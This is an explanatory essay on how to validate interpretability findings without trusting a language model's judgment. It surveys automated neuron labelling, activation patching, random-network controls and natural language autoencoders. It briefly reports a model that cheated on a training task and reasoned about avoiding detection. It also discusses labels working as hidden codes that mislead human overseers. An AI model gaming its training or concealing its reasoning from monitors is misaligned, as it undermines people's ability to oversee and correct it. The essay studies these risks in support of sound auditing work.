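# How to check interpretability findings without trusting a language model's judgment

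## Why language models grade interpretability findings, and why that is circular

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) until the network predicts text well. Researchers then have to work out what those weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability, the strand that tries to recover the procedure the network actually follows, attracts people who worry about safety, because a model could pass every test and still have learned something the tests never triggered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that tests of behaviour can confirm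 that a model has a capability but cannot establish that it lacks one.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". The network splits the text into tokens (here, roughly, words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

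Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: at the position of "is" it computes a weight for that word and each word before it, then copies over a mixture in which the heavily weighted words count most. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies back down to the original size; the numbers in the middle are the neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write a layer as

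$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors once the attention heads have made their addition and before the MLP layer has. All the numbers computed along the way are activations. After the last layer the network converts the vector at "is" into a probability for every possible next token.

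Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus all the contributions, and researchers can examine each contribution separately. A natural guess about the France prompt is that some head copies information about "France" to a later position and an MLP layer supplies "Paris". That guess describes a circuit, which is a set of components and connections claimed to carry out one behaviour.

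Components make awkward units, though, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $a$ as $\hat{a}$, a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $z$ is the set of weights. The first term penalises error in the rewritten activation, and the second pushes most weights to zero. On the word "France", researchers hope to find a handful of active features, perhaps one for European countries, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Joshi, Mueller and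 colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, note that several different dictionaries can reach similar values of the same objective, so a low error does not show that the SAE found the network's own concepts.

To learn whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the information a component carries, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Activation patching swaps in the activation that the network computes on a different input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate it with the France prompt and its twin, "the capital of Italy is". Run the network on Italy and save one head's output; run it on France, but insert the saved output at that head; see how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". With $M$ as the network's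 score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", the usual measure is

$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{France})}{M(\text{Italy}) - M(\text{France})}$$

If $M$ were −4 on the France prompt, +4 on the Italy prompt and +2 after the patch (invented numbers), the result would be 6/8, so that one head would account for three quarters of the difference. The measure can be above 1 or below 0, and it covers only what differs between the two prompts. Patching therefore misses whatever makes the network answer with a city, because that is the same in both prompts.

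The same operations test a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remaining behaviour matches the full model's, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, which leaves 20–40% to the rest of the network.

### Why models took over the work

Interventions show that a component matters, but someone still has to describe what it does, and models have too many components for people to do this by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gave this as its reason for using GPT-4, which wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. At ten minutes a neuron, a person would need about 51,000 hours, or some 25 working years. Researchers have since used SAEs to extract millions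 of features from commercial models. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* similarly concluded that explaining every computation in models the size of GPT-4 or larger will almost certainly take more automation.

In the resulting procedure, which is now standard, one language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description, such as "names of European countries". A second model receives the description and some new text and predicts where the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed this literature in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. In fourteen of the sixteen studies in their table of methods, a language model wrote the descriptions. People wrote them in the other two, both of which dealt with circuits. Automation has since extended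 to circuits as well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe a move from fixed one-shot workflows to agents that design their own experiments, and warn that evaluation methods have to keep pace.

### The circle

Set out in order, the difficulty is this:

1. People want to know whether a model can be trusted, and its behaviour on tests does not settle the matter.
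2. So they look inside it, where there is more than any team of people can read.
3. Language models write the findings, and language models score them.
4. The findings are therefore only as good as the judgment of those models.
5. Whether a language model's judgment deserves trust is what people wanted to know in step 1.

On its page, OpenAI presents the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research, and it hopes eventually to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems in them. Language models would then help produce the findings used to check language models. Such findings already influence how developers judge a model's conduct. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool built by training Claude to explain its own activations. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and Anthropic reports that the tool showed the model thinking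 about how to avoid detection.

Using an older or weaker model that people trust more as the interpreter might break the loop, but it would probably produce worse explanations. OpenAI found that the average score rose with the capability of the model writing the explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain its own internals generally did better than a different model trained for the same job, even when the other model was much more capable. On this evidence, the best available interpreter is often the model being examined.

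Grading one language model's explanations with another can mislead even when neither model is deceptive. Suppose that the feature labelled "names of European countries" really tracks any word that follows "capital of". If both models tend to interpret such passages as being about geography, and most of the test passages happen to be about Europe, the wrong label will score well. Barez and colleagues call this error propagation, and argue that a single explaining model repeats its systematic mistakes across every feature it handles, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another. They also warn of feedback loops, in which automated findings help to improve the models that then produce the next findings. Feldhus and Kopf object that when a second opaque model computes the score, a high number may reflect a good description or merely that model's skill at matching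 patterns.

Experiments have shown that the scores can mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on the activations of ordinary transformers with SAEs trained on the activations of transformers whose weights had been set at random. In many settings, the automatic explanation scores were similar. The average score can therefore be high even when the transformer has learned no computation to explain.

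In an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, asked whether people should trust the model that helps them audit other models. He thought there were probably clever ways around the problem, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other approaches to safety. This seems to be the most serious objection. Much of the value of looking inside a network is in getting a second line of evidence that doesn't fail when the first does, and a finding that rests on a model's judgment can't provide that because it fails whenever the judgment is wrong.

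Olah nevertheless said that he would gladly embrace automation if it proved the best path, and he suggested a compromise in which AI speeds up the research while people verify the important parts. Others accept the dependence as necessary for doing the work. Li and colleagues present model-written explanations as a scalable complement to existing techniques, but they used those techniques as the ground truth for training, so their explainers inherit the older methods' flaws. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception but still recommend it with guardrails, such as having human experts review a random sample of the explanations, 5% for instance. For a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations, or about four working years at ten minutes each. A large laboratory could staff this, but few academic groups could.

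### Proposing a claim and checking it

Evaluating interpretability findings is circular only if language models both make the claims and judge them. How a claim is tested matters much more than where it came from. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying, whether the factors came from a mathematician or a language model. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a description of what a component does is likewise a hypothesis until something validates it, and they complain that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

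A small case shows the difference a check makes, and also that people are not immune. It comes from a comment under *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong which argues that trust in a tool should fall as the tool grows more complex. The commenter had studied a tiny transformer that works character by character, reading off directly from the weights what its attention heads copy. One head boosted a closing bracket after attending to an opening one, so the commenter concluded that the network had learned to match parentheses. A few test sentences killed the idea: the head simply attended to the latest bracket, with no track of how deeply the brackets were nested. The tool was as simple as they come and it still misled. The commenter's conclusion was that what matters is whether a given claim is testable, however complicated the tool that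 produced it. (The commenter admits that watching attention on handwritten sentences is itself a weak test.)

A check is independent if its result would stay the same even if every language model involved shared the same mistaken view. Asking a second model whether "names of European countries" is a good label is not independent, because both models may make the same mistake. Patching the Italy activation into the France prompt comes much closer, since its result is calculated from the network's own output scores by a subtraction and a division. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda, proposes another arrangement, in which a language-model agent chooses the tools and makes the edits. An explanation counts as good only if it lets a domain expert catch the model's errors, and a diagnosis counts as good only if acting on it fixes the problem.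 In one example, a doctor reads that the model attributed a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common at that age, and knows that the assumption is wrong for this patient. This check relies on the doctor's judgment, so we have to trust that a fluent but false explanation would not have convinced the doctor too.

We can find where a finding depends on a language model's judgment by asking who wrote the claim, what computes the verdict, and what must be trusted for that verdict to mean anything. In the France patch, a person or a model may have written the claim that a certain head carries the country's name, and it does not matter which. Arithmetic on output scores computes the verdict. For that verdict to mean anything, we must trust the code that performs the swap, the choice of "Rome" against "Paris" as the measure, and the assumption that the network still works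 normally with an activation from another run spliced in. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that faithfulness scores change with the details of how researchers carry out the intervention. We must also trust the choice of prompts. If a language model picked them, a mistaken view could lead it to choose cases where the claim happens to hold, and the verdict would again depend on the model's judgment.

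### How much a check can support

Checks also differ in how strong a claim they can support. Joshi and colleagues sort them with a ladder from Judea Pearl's work on causality, using a model's refusal of a harmful request as their example.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read off from this layer |
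| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer alters refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a trick got the model to comply, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have produced refusal in this one instance |

Evidence on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. A model-written label that predicts where a feature is active is on the lowest rung, and doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. A circuit found by ablation is on the middle rung. The ablation shows that the circuit affects the behaviour on the prompts tried, but other routes through the network may do the same job, so the evidence supports calling it "a circuit" for that behaviour but not "the circuit".

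Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim must state which other variables stay fixed. Such claims look easier to test in networks than in patients, since anyone can rerun the same prompt with one internal value changed, but the paper leaves open when this kind of patching meets the requirement in a transformer.

They also compared language with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, readers could take the wording to assert more than the method established. The count is a pilot, and it relies on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, though authors may use those verbs more loosely. The paper also warns that a pattern in the annotators' confidence may reflect "model-specific calibration", which suggests that language models did some of the annotating.

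Whether a check tests causation is separate from whether it relies on a language model's judgment. Counting how often a feature is active on the word "France" requires no model's judgment, but it shows only an association. Pushing a model's activations in some direction and asking an LLM judge whether the replies became more polite is an intervention, but the result still depends on the LLM's judgment.

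## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

The usual method of writing and scoring labels dates from May 2023, when Steven Bills, William Saunders and eight colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers soon tested the labels against GPT-2 itself, so this is a rare case where anyone can compare a language model's assessment of its own findings with independent evidence.

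### Label, simulate, score

The OpenAI group ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 label each neuron from the 20 passages on which it was most active. A separate use of GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage from the label alone. With $a_i$ as the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ as the simulated one, and bars for averages, the score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

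$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds to places in Europe, most strongly to countries, and GPT-4 has labelled it "names of European countries". Here is the label's score on the five-token passage "France beat Italy in Lyon". All the numbers are invented.

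| Token | Real activation | "European countries", read strictly | "European countries", read loosely | "Places in Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| beat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The real activations are measurements that anyone can reproduce by running GPT-2 on the passage, and the correlation is arithmetic. Everything to the right of the activations depends on how the simulator applies the label. If it applies "countries" loosely enough to give Lyon a 5, the score rises from 0.84 to 0.98 although neither the neuron nor the label has changed, and the wrong label then scores higher than the right one.

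The neuron's measured activations still limit how much a lenient simulator can raise a label's score. If GPT-4 had labelled the neuron "verbs" and the simulator had predicted 10 on "beat" and 0 elsewhere, the score would have been about −0.59, even if the label had seemed plausible to GPT-4 in both roles. So the method can catch gross errors without anyone's judgment. It is weak at catching errors that GPT-4 makes both when it writes a label and when it simulates the neuron from that label, such as blurring countries with cities.

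A label could also work as a private code that helps the simulator but misleads people. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, reports that the OpenAI group worried about this and checked that people did prefer the higher-scoring labels. In general, a language model that scores labels written by a language model can accept misleading ones.

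Even with GPT-4 as the judge, most labels scored poorly. Scores were generally lower in deeper layers, and the average at layer 10 was 0.147. The OpenAI group also searched for better units by adjusting directions in activation space until the simulator could predict them well, which raised the layer's average to 0.718. This shows that describable directions exist, but the search optimised the score itself, so it would also have favoured any direction that GPT-4 scored too highly.

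The group also found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people, and that the simulator had not reached human performance. On OpenAI's first count, just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the group said most of these neurons were not very interesting.

### OpenAI's ablation check

Correlation shows whether a label predicts a neuron's activity. To find out whether the prediction is good enough for GPT-2's own purposes, the group replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities moved. Their yardstick was the damage done by replacing the activation with its average, which amounts to having no explanation at all. In the notation that Atkinson and Feucht use, $m(x)$ is GPT-2's output on text $x$, $n=s(x)$ means that neuron $n$ takes its simulated values, $n=\mu$ means that it takes its average,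 and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

If the average value shifted the output by 0.010 and the simulated values shifted it by 0.004, the score would be 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The group found correlation a reasonable substitute for this more compute-intensive test, and used correlation for most of the work.

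The ablation check intervenes on GPT-2 and scores the label by the effect on GPT-2's outputs. But the activations put into the network still come from the simulator's reading of the label, so a loose reading can raise this score too. The check also doesn't show what the neuron is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. In both cases, the label "full stops" would predict the neuron's activity perfectly and earn a perfect ablation score.

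### Testing the most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 labels had reached that score, roughly 0.6% of the total. They treated the label "days of the week", for example, as a claim that the neuron is active on every day of the week and on nothing else.

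To look for days that didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. To look for activity on text that didn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge which of it fit. They then ran GPT-2 XL on the sentences and counted the neuron as active if its activation was above zero.

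Precision, the share of examples fitting the label that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of the neuron's active examples that the label covered, was 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56 over the 300 neurons. It was 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons, so GPT-4's labels were informative, but they were wrong often enough that the researchers thought it risky to rely on them.

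The neuron that GPT-4 labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that didn't. GPT-4 had apparently overlooked the role of "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, for example changing "minor turning point" to "major turning point". They inspected by hand 100 labels that left some of the neuron's activity unexplained. At least six had this problem with opposites, and in most of the others the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to the label.

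A label can score well and be this wrong because of the texts on which the simulator works. The score rested on ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a label that reads "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of that is

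$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

so with $p$ at one in a thousand, the false label gets a perfect score 199 times out of 200. When the researchers deliberately wrote sentences for everything the label covers, half of them would contain "2001", and precision would be 0.5. Better judgment in the simulator would not help, because it never sees the text that would expose the label.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a trend hard to detect. The cutoff at zero was also strict. OpenAI had said only that these labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so a label could be right about that and still fail on weak activations. But a reader who sees "days of the week" next to a neuron will take it to describe all of the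 neuron's activity, and Huang and colleagues tested that reading.

GPT-3.5 built these test sets, so they relied partly on a model's judgment. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and threw out the rest. The result therefore depends on people deciding, for example, whether "Thursday" is a day of the week, which is much easier than deciding whether a label explains a neuron.

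Many labels are too vague to check easily. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Another common pattern is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. A person who wrote that label could explain what they meant, but the pipeline produces only the label. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations written in a programming language might work better, since anyone can run a program to see what it covers.

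### Swapping activations to test for causal effect

The second test used no language model as a judge. Huang and colleagues picked tasks that GPT-2 XL gets right and that depend on one concept. Their simplest example is the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons represents the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The score for this activation patching test is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model's next token is the predicted one.

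They chose six concepts, among them numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, which between them covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels (27%), and wrote two tasks for each. One asked for the capital of a country and another for a distance in miles converted to kilometres. For each task they formed 256 pairs of prompts. They then swapped the top 1% of neurons, the top 6% and so on up to 100%, ranking the neurons in three different ways:

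- by GPT-4's score for a label that mentions the concept;
- by a plain count of how well a neuron's activity followed the relevant words in the test prompts;
- at random.

Ranking neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as ranking them at random for finding which ones to edit to change how GPT-2 handles a concept. The only exception was numbers, where the labels beat chance but did much worse than the plain count.

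The swap itself clearly worked, since replacing all the neurons in a block of layers changed the answers on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons ranked highest by the plain count accounted for 80% of that effect, so the activations contained information about which neurons mattered that the labels had lost. However, the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A label might therefore describe a neuron's activity correctly and still do badly on this test, because the neuron has no visible effect of its own. Huang and colleagues took the result as a reason to doubt both GPT-4 as the explainer and neurons as the unit of explanation.

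We have to trust the choice of tasks here, because a concept could matter in a task that nobody tried. The researchers admit this, but argue that each failed task still lowers confidence in the label.

### Controls: the dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. That analysis tests each of the many small volumes in a scan, so some pass by luck. If 100,000 volumes each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, about 100 will. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability needs the same kind of test. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and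 fed it 300 film reviews. Several patterns in its activations still correlated significantly with whether the review was favourable, and a small classifier trained on those activations did better than guessing.

One proposal is to treat a network with random weights as the null hypothesis. Researchers run their method on the trained network and on a randomised copy, and count a finding only if it clearly differs from the result on the copy. This control needs no judge, because randomising the weights ensures that the copy contains nothing learned in training. If a language model scores the labels, any leniency raises both networks' scores. When the two scores are close, the trained network's score is not evidence of learning.

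Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, an open family of transformers, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on the model before any training, and on copies whose weights they had redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of passages.

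For the largest model, the scores of the random networks overlapped with those of the trained one. The random and trained networks' scores differed more for the small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate random from trained networks when the transformer has only one layer. Scores were near chance in a further control, in which the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

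That last control suggests why random networks do so well. Normally a word enters the network as the same vector each time, and multiplying it by random matrices scrambles it in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore still find a direction for a single word, as one did for *papers* in the untrained Pythia-6.9B. Llama's label for this feature mentioned academic papers, court documents and printed materials, though the passage with the highest activation was about abrasive papers. A scorer can do well with such a label by looking for the word.

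This is the main reply to the result, and Heap and his colleagues make it themselves. Labels for single-word features can be perfectly true, and the scorer is right to accept them. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They measured how a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "papers" has $H=0$, and one spread evenly over eight words has $H=3$. In the trained model entropy rose with depth, and some features had both high entropy and high label scores. In the random networks entropy stayed lower and did not rise, and a wider spread went with a worse score.

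I think the reply is correct about individual labels but does little to defend the average score. The score measures how well a label fits the activity. People cite it as evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, but it doesn't distinguish "papers" in an untrained network from a real discovery. Entropy does better on this sample, and we can compute it without asking a language model anything.

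### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the transformer. They began with synthetic data, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each artificial activation from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover the directions, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

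In the version where some features are much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained 67% of the variance. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different combinations of a few vectors can approximate the same activation, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are right. The test used no language model. Its weakness is that the features were independent of one another, unlike those in real models, though the researchers reply that correlations would only make the problem harder.

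They compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a random encoder, and the third could train its decoder directions but had to keep them at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature and used it to sort 100 passages, half active and half inactive. With the BatchTopK design, the third version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

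That comparison is weaker than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. More importantly, this version trained its encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is all that a label has to predict. The version with a random encoder is a fairer test for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. So the 0.88 shows that labels can score well when directions are nearly random, but not that they can when the encoder is random too.

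In the editing test, the researchers swapped in feature values from "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. Scoring this requires no judge, and the nearly random SAE got 0.73 against 0.72 for the normal one. An intervention can therefore avoid model judgment and still fail to distinguish a learned dictionary from an almost random one, which only becomes clear when someone runs both.

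Méloux and colleagues call passing the random-network test a "very low bar" for interpretability. The test rules out findings that would also turn up in a random network. Several incompatible explanations of a trained network can still fit the data equally well, and comparing it with a random copy doesn't help researchers choose among them. Researchers can run a harder test on networks with planted circuits, where they know which mechanism is present.

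### Human raters, and scoring without a label

Having people test the explanations also avoids relying on GPT-4 to check its own work, since people's mistakes are at least not GPT-4's. Barez and colleagues recommend showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing them with people who saw no explanation. The choice of inputs matters as much here as it did for the simulator. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write feature labels. In its test, three annotators read a label and picked which of two texts activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning but did not activate it. With labels from the new method, they got 43.67 out of 50 right on average, where guessing would give 25. OpenAI's five random passages lacked near-miss texts of this sort.

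Written labels make scores ambiguous, because a low score may mean a bad feature or a bad description of a good one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided labels by showing readers five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and asking for the odd one out. The correct answer is known from measurement, and no model has to write anything. Human readers found the intruder 65% of the time over 56 features, against 20% for guessing. However, the only readers were the two researchers themselves, who are rather expert.

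Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its accuracy per feature had a correlation of 0.84 with the humans'. That supports using a model as a cheap reader for this task. But the models agreed even more closely with each other. The correlation was 0.91 between Claude and QwQ 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 0.78 between QwQ and the humans. The difference could come from mistakes that the models share, or just from noise, since the people saw 10 to 20 prompts per feature and the models saw 100. Either way, the test shows that a feature has a pattern a reader can spot, but not what the pattern is. It therefore can't replace a check on a particular label, or on the written descriptions of whole activations that natural language autoencoders produce.

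*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the difficulties of human rating at scale for image models. Most earlier studies asked people whether a label fitted the images on which a neuron was most active, which measures recall alone. The label "animals" would pass this test for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because it fits every top image. To catch the error, raters must also judge images on which the neuron is inactive, but then their mistakes can outnumber their correct marks. The study found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 show the concept, such a rater will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

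Having three people rate every image for a single label would cost about $600. The study cut this by a factor of roughly 150, partly by using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose which images people should see. The answers are reweighted afterwards, so SigLIP's errors in choosing images make the estimate noisier but not biased. One variant also uses SigLIP's own ratings as a starting estimate, which the human ratings then revise, so its errors can bias the result. The later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), budgets about $2.20 per label for three raters and 180 images, with an expected error of 20–25% in the resulting correlation. If text cost the same as images, checking one label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

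## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which check a description by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) tests whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation it describes, without using human raters or an LLM judge. One network writes the description, another turns it back into a vector, and the score is the distance between that vector and the original. Each description covers a whole activation at one token, whereas GPT-4's labels each covered a single neuron. Anthropic uses the method to audit new Claude models before release.

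### From activation to English and back

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer is a complete copy. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, replacing the vector of a placeholder token in the prompt with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The activation reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. It reads the snippets, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

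With $h$ as the activation, $z$ as a text that the verbalizer (AV) writes for it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ as the vector that the reconstructor makes from that text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The group reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

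where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers scale all vectors to length 1, so the squared error between two vectors at angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$. If the rebuilt vectors had a cosine of 0.9 with the originals, the error would be 0.2, and if guessing the average gave an error of 0.6 (both numbers invented), the FVE would be $1-0.2/0.6\approx0.67$. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

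Neither copy can do its job without training. When the researchers tried unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The prompt asked Opus to say which features a language model would use to predict the next token, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". The researchers admit that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. This warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

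After that, training uses no more supplied descriptions. The verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with smaller reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to map the same candidates to the original activations. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

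The loss does not require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The group also added a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. The English stays fluent because Claude's summaries were fluent and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to them.

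### Why a numerical score can still rest on a model

The error is the difference between the measured activation and the rebuilt one. But a language model rebuilds the activation from the description, and that model was trained alongside the one that wrote the description.

If the verbalizer wrote "Italy" whenever an activation concerned France, as with the prompt "The capital of France is", the reconstructor would learn to turn "Italy" into the France activation, because it is trained on the verbalizer's texts. The reconstruction error would be as small as if the text were true, so the loss would not correct the mistake, and readers would be misled. The warm start makes this particular swap unlikely, because Claude's summaries used "France" for France.

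A high FVE shows that the text carries information about the activation, though not necessarily in the ordinary meaning of its words. If the text were unrelated to the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, and the FVE would be 0. The check is not independent, because a false text can pass if the two copies share a mistaken convention.

### What the group did to test it

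To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the verbalizer's texts and measured how much the FVE fell. It fell only slightly when they paraphrased the texts, shuffled the bullet points or translated them into French, and these drops did not grow during training. Translation into French should have removed any information hidden in odd word choices. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or condensed the text to two or three sentences. The researchers attribute these larger drops to the information that the rewrites remove. That makes sense for the condensed version, but the drop after removing contradictory claims implies that the reconstructor had been using statements that cannot all be true.

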